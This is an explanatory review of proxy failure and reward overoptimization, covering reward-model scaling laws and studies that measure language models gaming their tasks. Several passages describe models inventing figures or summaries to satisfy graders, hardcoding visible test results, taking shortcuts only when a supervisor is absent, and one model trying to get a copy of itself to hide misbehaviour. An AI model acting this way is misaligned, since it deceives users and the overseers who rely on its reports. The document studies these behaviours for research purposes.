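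The exact corrections require the lender to know what manipulation costs, and they assume that it costs everyone the same. If c is 1 for half the applicants and 4 for the rest, scores rise by 4 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. Subtracting the average of 2.5 leaves the first group 1.5 points too high and the second 1.5 points too low, so the lender favours applicants who can manipulate their scores at less cost, such as those with generous relatives. The model also differs from the British episode of 1972. In the model, applicants' true savings predict repayment as well as before, and the lender can calculate the distortion in advance. In Britain, the relation between money and income changed, and the Bank had no past data on how banks would compete once they were freed from controls.

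### A general theory of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), who work across neuroscience, economics and biology, attempt a broader unification in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that one mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*, operates in brains, markets and evolution. A *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for it. This doesn't require a conscious regulator or any intent from the agents.

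Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal, such as drilling pupils with old exam papers. John and colleagues think that more complex systems are more likely to offer easy ways of doing this, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the idea.

In John and colleagues' account of addiction, the brain strengthens actions that are followed by bursts of dopamine, a chemical signal that normally reflects how valuable an action was. Many drugs raise dopamine directly, so drug-taking becomes a habit regardless of its effect on the person's welfare. Their evolutionary examples include the opossum, which can bear more young than it has teats. One observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. The race to reach a teat selects for speed, a plausible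 sign of health, but John and colleagues argue that it also favours young that put too much of their growth into strong forelimbs.

The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A company whose departments inflate their sales figures will eventually go bankrupt unless its managers stop them, so competition limits how inaccurate the figures can become. In other cases, the regulator and the agents end up in an arms race. Early in pregnancy, for example, the mother's body uses a hormone as a sign that an embryo is viable. Embryos evolved to make a longer-lasting version of the hormone, mothers' bodies came to require more of it, and human embryos now produce very large amounts.

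The journal published the article with 20 commentaries. In one, *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024), Browning and Veit found the case for a single phenomenon convincing. Other commentators disputed the examples. Nonacs argued that a peahen's goal is to have successful offspring, and that a mate with a showy tail gives her sons whom other peahens will choose, so the tail hasn't failed as a proxy. Pernu argued similarly that addiction is a success from the perspective of the dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that no goal is the correct one, and that whether a proxy has failed always depends on whose goal an observer has in mind. For example, a peafowl population would waste less energy without extravagant tails, even if each showy male benefits from his.

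This reply is consistent, but it weakens the evolutionary evidence. An education authority can announce its goal before anyone looks at the results, and others can check whether it was met. Researchers have to assign a goal to a peahen because she can't state one, and their choice largely determines whether the proxy has failed.

The commentaries also led John and colleagues to distinguish two kinds of failure. In *open* failure the proxy was poor from the start, and in *closed* failure it gets worse because agents pursue it. They argue that relying more heavily on the proxy may help in open failure but tends to do harm in closed failure. This advice is too simple for a proxy with a fixed flaw, because in the results on tails, stricter selection undoes its own gains even though the proxy's errors do not change.

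The theory fits best where feedback is repeated and agents can keep, copy or inherit an easy way of raising the proxy. A drilling method can spread from school to school, a trait can spread through a population, and a program can learn to circle in a lagoon. These cases share a mechanism, whether or not anybody intended the result. Luck can't spread this way. If other schools copy the methods of a school that came first by chance, they don't inherit its chance errors, so the optimizer's curse fits the theory only in that somebody selected on an imperfect measure. John and colleagues also list Goodhart's law among government incentive schemes that people game. That description fits bonuses for test scores much better than it fits £M3, which the banks raised only as a by-product.

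## Experiments that track the proxy and the true score together

Observers can't easily tell whether a proxy has failed when they disagree about the goal, as with the peahen, or can't measure it. Researchers avoid this problem in controlled experiments by choosing a goal that a computer can score. Most of these experiments use language models, because developers routinely train them against a proxy, the reward model.

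### A large model as the judge

Testing a reward model by asking people to judge the answers at every step of the optimization would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. Each smaller model was therefore a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for human preferences.

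The experiments optimized a language model's answers against the small model and recorded the proxy and true scores. One method was best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the language model unchanged. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues called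 this *overoptimization*.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

To draw such a curve, a researcher needs a scale for optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. For any answer, we can divide the probability that the optimized model writes it by the probability that the original model does. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the optimized model writes.

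Suppose the old model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the new one always answers "yes". "Yes" is now twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If the old model had answered "yes" only once in 1,000 attempts, the KL divergence would be 6.9. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero.

For best-of-n sampling, there is a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. For large n, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

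### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the curves took a simple form when they used the square root of the KL divergence, d, as the measure of distance. If G is the gain in the gold score over the original model, then

best-of-n: G = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: G = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, α is how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β determines how quickly the rise slows and reverses.

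The best-of-n curve is a parabola with a slope of α − 2βd. It peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α ÷ (2β), and the gain there is α² ÷ (4β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
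| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these constants, best-of-n sampling is hard to overdo. Sampling ten answers brings most of the possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 instead of 1,400 loses only 7% of it. If the reward model were worse, with a β of 0.4, the gain would peak at about 12 answers and would be half as large there.

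The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1), where the gain is β × d. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small distances, because its slope at the origin is infinite.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good for a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

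KL divergences are comparable only within one method. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. This is partly because changes that affect neither score, such as choosing between two equally good phrasings, still add to the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

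Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors a higher proxy score never predicts a lower gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, among which longer ones may be better, and then scores the very long answers that optimization produces.

### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

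As the reward models grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; reward models trained on fewer were hardly better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger, more capable model exploited the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger model gained less because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

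The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping earlier. This is a different problem from the one that Kwa and colleagues later proved for heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also limited how much each update could change the model, which had its own effect.

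Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected larger gains from collecting new comparisons during training. If a developer divides the total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, their formula implies an extra gain of β × d × ln k. The gain at the peak of a single round is β × d, so four rounds covering the same total distance would produce about 2.4 times as much. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for large k because it predicts that gains grow without limit.

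### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some newer training methods have no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model to make the answers people preferred more likely relative to the ones they rejected. Without a reward model there is no proxy score to track, and it was unclear whether these methods could overoptimize anything.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. In place of the gold model, they used GPT-4, a larger language model, to compare each summary with one from the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell. Models allowed to move far from the original often did best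 after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

Their explanation is that the preferences leave too much undecided. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. The data imply only that A and B should be equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time fits perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives C and gives A and B equally rarely. In a real dataset nearly every possible answer is unrated, so training can make unrated answers more likely without fitting the data any worse.

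Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but their best-of-n curve, a parabola in d, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the general rise and fall better than it supports either formula. It also casts doubt on the common practice of monitoring training by how accurately a model predicts people's preferences, because that accuracy had little relation to how often the model's summaries won.

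### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If training uses N comparisons (the paper's own letter is M) and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the average gain in the true score is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pN)))

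Here σ is the standard deviation of the true score among possible answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities in brackets sets the limit. The formula resembles the one for the highest of many draws from a normal distribution, a value that grows roughly as the square root of twice the logarithm of the number of draws. K limits how strictly the model can select, and N limits how many answers it has any information about.

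The law implies that extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns. If p were 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only about 38%. The law also suggests that developers should optimize further as they collect more data, with K growing in line with the logarithm of N. For best-of-n sampling, this means that a developer with twice as many comparisons can choose from about twice as many answers. But developers can't use the law to work out how far to optimize in the first place, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

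Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on N of the judge's verdicts, with N ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used it to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each N, they recorded the highest true score across the different numbers of answers. For the smallest reward model, the curve a + b × √(ln N) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 57% for a straight line in N.

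This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but it only weakly supports the square root. A curve based on ln N itself explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the square root when the judge's verdicts were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves have almost the same shape. If they agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger reward models when the verdicts had no noise, but the constant a, which the theory doesn't include, gives the curve extra freedom to fit.

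The law also levels off and never falls, unlike Gao and colleagues' curves, because Aouad and colleagues derive it for the best possible use of the data. To prove that the limit is nearly attainable, they use a proxy that gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons. Such a proxy already includes the right amount of shrinkage, so optimizing it further can't reduce the true score on average. Real reward models aren't so well calibrated and can still be overoptimized. The experiment avoids the decline by using the judge to find the best number of answers, which a developer without access to the true score couldn't do.

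### What a simulated judge leaves out

In the riddle experiment, the answer that the reward model ranked highest out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". Nearly everyone who knows the riddle would prefer "A sponge", but the experiment used the gold model's score as its standard, so the extra optimization counted as an improvement.

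The total discrepancy between a reward model and what people want has two parts:

(reward model − judge) + (judge − people)

The experiments measure only the first part. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even human labellers may choose answers that only appear to match their wishes. The second part could make the problem worse than the curves suggest, particularly if the judge and the reward model share a weakness. If both overrate long answers, the judge's score will keep rising as the answers grow too long, and the results will look like success. Gao and colleagues' models all came from the GPT-3 family, which makes shared weaknesses likely. Aouad and colleagues used a better design, with the judge and the reward models from different families, but they too leave a test with human preferences to later work.

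Experiments with a simulated judge can still show that overoptimization can happen without careless labellers or inconsistent preferences, since Gao and colleagues' judge was perfectly consistent. They can also show which changes to a reward model help, as long as those changes would also help with human preferences. They can't show the KL divergence at which answers start to get worse for people, because α and β describe agreement with the simulated judge.

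### Small worlds with a known reward

Researchers can avoid a simulated judge by writing the true reward themselves. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They optimized each proxy under increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below a level it had reached earlier.

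The figure shows that such falls don't depend on language models or on a carefully chosen example. It depends on the worlds and on how the researchers blended the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often falls happen in practice. A case without a fall isn't necessarily a success, because the true reward may have risen only slightly and then stayed there.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, each reward rises fastest in one direction as a program changes how often it takes each action. At first, the program can move straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually the frequency of some action reaches zero and can't fall further, so the program has to turn and follow that boundary. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

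This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the directions of the proxy and the true reward are at most 30° apart. Any step within 60° of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of the true reward's direction and can't lower the true reward. The program stops when its steps no longer meet this condition. In Karwowski and colleagues' tests, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, because it is designed for the worst true reward within the designer's limit, and the actual one usually conflicts less with the proxy. The designer also needs to know the limit, which is hard to establish for a goal that nobody can write down.

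*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments from 2017, gives a program a visible reward and separately keeps a hidden score of how well it does what the designer intended. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these environments to text and trained language models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. One environment is a simplified boat race in which a boat earns points by crossing arrows on the track in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for a boat that completes laps.

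In another world, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalizes it. Models with 7 billion parameters typically reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Since 40 is roughly the highest possible visible reward, the larger model had probably learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

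Unlike the models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, these models scored near the bottom on both measures before training, so in the supervisor's world training improved the hidden score too, though by less than the visible one. Çağatan and Zhao think the models settled on the first strategy they found that earned reward and never tried the intended one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Rewarding individual steps more precisely didn't help either, because a model can't learn from a strategy it never tries.

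Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them or describing the task. One scored −9 on the boat race's hidden measure, but 22 after they told it to complete laps. Much of its original failure was therefore due to the missing task description.

### Rewarding the style of a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no questions about American law. They rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. The true score was whether the model answered correctly. On 320 test questions, citations and legal terms became about ten times as common, the average length rose from 107 words to 193, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

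Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The model had been told to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so dropped from 90% to 11%. The roughly 35 remaining answers were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, but the sample is too small to show that the model's legal reasoning was intact.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and argue that never answering is the best response to such a reward. A more mundane explanation, that many responses were cut off just before the answer, fits their results at least as well. The software cut off every response at 256 tokens (pieces of words), and by the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long. The reward kept rising with length beyond the limit and did not depend on whether an answer appeared. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations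 and that repeating the test with a higher limit would do so.

How much the training harmed the goal also depends on how the true score counts missing answers. The accuracy figures count them as wrong. Sahoo and Shenk also use a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The model's score on that measure fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because its original answers were little better than guesses. A user who needs a decision would care about accuracy, but one who would act on a wrong answer might prefer the second measure.

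Sahoo and Shenk had designed another score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly. It turned out to depend almost entirely on length, which the training was already pushing to its limit. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated good responses from bad ones.

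## AI systems that satisfy the specification and miss the intent

Sahoo and Shenk chose a flawed reward on purpose. Developers more often discover a flaw when a system exploits it, and for years such discoveries were the main evidence of specification gaming. The boat-racing program from 2016 is probably the best-known example. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and travelling the wrong way as it circled in the lagoon, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

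Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues keep a public list of these cases. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for appearing to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. In a case from 1994, a programmer bred virtual creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over.

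*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a newer case at OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models OpenAI trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, and several of these mentioned such creatures excessively.

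A single case proves that a failure can happen. The list of reported cases shows that the failure isn't limited to one method, since its entries range from evolved creatures to language models. The list can't provide a rate, because nobody counted the systems that did what their designers intended. If researchers had trained 1,000 systems, 80 cases would mean a rate of 8%, but if they had trained a million, the rate would be 0.008%. People tend to report surprising or funny cases, and they can't report exploits they never noticed. The list could grow because systems are gaming their tasks more often or because more people are looking for cases.

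### Counting exploits

In June 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published two rates of specification gaming for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers). o3 gamed the task in 0.7% of its runs on METR's general suite of software tasks, but in just over 30% on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The second rate is more than 40 times the first. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites the RE-Bench result among its evidence for the problem. One likely reason for the difference is that RE-Bench tasks ask for the highest possible score and usually let the model run the scoring code, so exploiting a flaw in the code can raise the score, and the model can find flaws by running it.

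*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks, such as searching a service's logs for the cause of a fault. Each task has an honest solution, but the workspace also offers shortcuts like those that public benchmarks often leave open. A program logs everything the model does and applies fixed rules to detect shortcuts, which count as exploits even when the final answer is right. The rules cover reading answers from neighbouring files, altering the scoring code and faking intermediate results.

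In one task, the model has to extract certain identification numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found a file in a neighbouring folder that already held the numbers and copied them in two steps. The instructions didn't mention this file or prohibit using it. An analyst who found a ready-made index at work might use it without hesitation, though many people would call what o3 did cheating.

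Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. The shortcut rate was 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model attempted 40 tasks, most likely scored step by step, and 35 chains of linked tasks. The published confidence intervals correspond to about 275 scored runs per model, so observing no shortcuts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

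Thaman then closed loopholes in four ways, including removing the neighbouring files and moving the grader out of the model's reach. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Each change alone reduced exploits by 20% to 42%. With the extra file gone, o3 solved the log task without an exploit. The exploit rate therefore depends heavily on the workspace as well as the model. However, the fixed rules detect only familiar kinds of exploit, so a model that found a new kind would be counted as honest.

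Roth and colleagues planted the loopholes themselves, which let a program detect their use with certainty. Language models played text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a few files. Depending on the game, these included the solution, the game's buggy code, or the opponent's private instructions. Twelve models played 21 games, with five rounds of three consecutive plays each. A round counted as hacked if the model used a planted loophole in any of the three plays. The models hacked 17.2% of rounds on average, from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

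A model's behaviour with one loophole did not reliably predict its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited a bug in 28% of rounds. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of rounds but tampered with them in only 5.7%. The bug rates are imprecise because only five games had a planted bug, which left about 25 rounds per model. GPT-5.4's true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 49%. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, or trigger a bug because it misunderstood the game.

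Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, went beyond coding and games. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the model's developers or users didn't intend it. In one of their eight settings, a customer-service model must end each conversation with a link for rating its performance. It games the task if it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, the model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grading script checks only the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary of the missing article. All the leading models they tested gamed most of the settings at least occasionally, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least.

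### Failing the hidden tests without cheating

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking without looking for exploits. It gives coding agents 30 tasks that involve writing whole programs, from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the percentage of visible tests a program passes minus the percentage of held-out tests it passes.

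Over roughly 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it averaged between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for a solution. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length was only a rough predictor.

The most blatant exploit came from an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agent worked out the expected result of each visible test in advance and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded it because the later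 version had a higher visible score.

Such exploits were rare. A more typical program was a database that handled each kind of query correctly but failed when a user combined them. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent wasn't gaming the tests deliberately, and a conscientious but inexperienced programmer might produce the same result. Most of what they call reward hacking is therefore closer to incompetence that the visible tests failed to detect. This would explain why weaker models had larger gaps. In Thaman's results, by contrast, the older and less capable GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of runs, and o3 did in 11.8%.

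Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, with mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of conflicting demands.

### Why these rates can't be pooled

The four studies count different things:

| Study | What counts | Unit | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
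| Thaman | Breaking a fixed rule | Step or chain | 0% to 13.9% by model |
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted loophole | Three games | 8.5% to 28.5% by model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible minus held-out score | Whole program | 43 to 48 points for Claude Code |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Unintended act that scores highly | One run, or a difference between two groups | Gaming in most settings by every leading model |

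The rate at which o3 gamed its tasks varied so much between evaluations that an average would be misleading. It gamed 0.7% of runs on METR's general suite, just over 30% on RE-Bench, 11.8% on Thaman's tasks and 16% of rounds in the text games. The average of these rates is about 15%, but a different mixture of tasks could give almost any figure between 1% and 30%.

The measured rate of gaming depends on the unit counted, even when behaviour stays the same. If a model used a loophole in 10% of games, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 27% of three-game rounds. The scoring formula can also affect the rate. In the customer-service setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues take the rate at which a model withholds the link from angry customers, subtract the rate for friendly ones, and count any negative result as zero. Suppose a model forgets the link in 10% of conversations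 with either kind of customer. With 100 conversations of each kind, chance differences would give it an average gaming rate of about 1.7%, because negative differences no longer offset positive ones.

For a similar reason, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) chose not to compute a pooled figure in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of 373 studies. They also describe METR's 2025 cases as examples from particular tasks and software, not estimates of how common the behaviour is.

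Comparisons within one study are safer, because the definition and the unit stay fixed. In two of the studies, models took more shortcuts when the tasks were harder to complete honestly. Thaman made the tasks longer and the time limits tighter without adding loopholes, and the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Claude is too small to be significant by itself, but 13 increases out of 13 would be very unlikely by chance. Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle and added disks to a stacking puzzle, and the rate rose with difficulty for most models.

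### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward can teach a system to exploit that reward, as the boat race and Çağatan and Zhao's text worlds show. It is harder to establish whether such training also makes a model more likely to game tasks it wasn't trained on.

Thaman's main evidence is a comparison of two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave them the same architecture and first trained both on the same data, then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, or roughly 2 runs against 38. The gap is too large to plausibly be chance, and architecture and early training can't explain it because the models share both.

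But reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, or the examples of good answers may have taught V3 to avoid them. To separate these explanations, a researcher would also have to test the models' common ancestor, before either kind of further training. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. The paper also reports that the gap appears in all four families of tasks, but V3's rates in the families (0.4% to 0.8%) can't be simple shares of its runs, because a single exploit among the roughly 70 runs in a family would already be 1.4%.

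Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed the specification more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 was 56%. Thaman compared V3 with R1-Zero, a relative of R1, and found that R1-Zero gamed 23 times as often. The two studies used different tasks, and DeepSeek gave R1 other training besides reinforcement learning, so either difference could explain the gap between their results.

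Greater ability explains part of the increase, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The OLMo pair, from an openly documented family of models, reduces this problem because the earlier model had already learned from examples how to reason. This pair showed the smallest increase, 32%, but the later model had also been trained on people's preferences, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

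Across the pairs, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others. The developers had used coding problems for reinforcement learning, so the models may have learned exploits there and carried them over to similar tasks. They may instead have picked up a general habit of reasoning about what earns a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right because they have no access to the training data. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with loopholes in only one version of the tasks, and comparing the copies on new tasks.

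Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to high rates of gaming. The Claude 4.5 models took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and Thaman classes them as trained with both reinforcement learning and other methods to make them safe and helpful. The evidence supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning for reasoning tends to increase gaming when there isn't enough training to counter it.

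### Whether a model knows that the result is unwanted

In Thaman's data, 72% of the exploits by models that display their reasoning came with an explicit rationale. R1-Zero, for example, had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, invented plausible figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission in the time available. This rationale shows that the exploit wasn't an accident, but not that the model recognized it as unwanted, since it described the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort. The displayed reasoning may also leave out what led to the choice.

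Roth and colleagues present examples that are harder to excuse, in which a model states the rules of the game, dismisses the legitimate ways to play and then uses the loophole. They also argue that repetition shows intent. Over ten consecutive games of Wordle, models that had used the solution file once almost always used it again. But a model that took the file to be allowed would also keep using it. Differences between rounds can produce the same pattern. If a model that cheats in 90% of games played half the rounds and a model that never cheats played the other half, the overall rate of cheating would be 45%, but the rate after a first instance would be 90%.

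A better test is to tell the model that the exploit is unwanted. When Roth and colleagues banned hacking and unintended behaviour, gaming rates fell for all five models they tested, but none reached zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the model not to use the particular exploit. This almost eliminated gaming in a setting where models could meet a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it had less effect in the coding settings. The reductions suggest that some of the original gaming came from doubt about what was allowed. A missing rule can't explain the exploits that remained, though a model may have failed to apply the rule to its particular case. Instructions don't always help. MIRI's overview lists a gaming rate of 80% with an original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the designer probably intended. The rise may be due to chance, but the request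 clearly didn't solve the problem.

Attempts to hide an exploit suggest more strongly than a rationale does that a model considers the exploit unacceptable, since it has no reason to conceal what it considers acceptable. According to METR (2026), OpenAI shared incidents in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI model host Hugging Face during a security test seemed mainly focused on how the test's scorer worked.

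### One model, three time horizons

METR meant to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the model's cheating made this almost impossible. METR's usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can work without stopping. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

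METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The estimate of the horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

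- As failures, which is METR's usual practice, they give a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes, they give a horizon of over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

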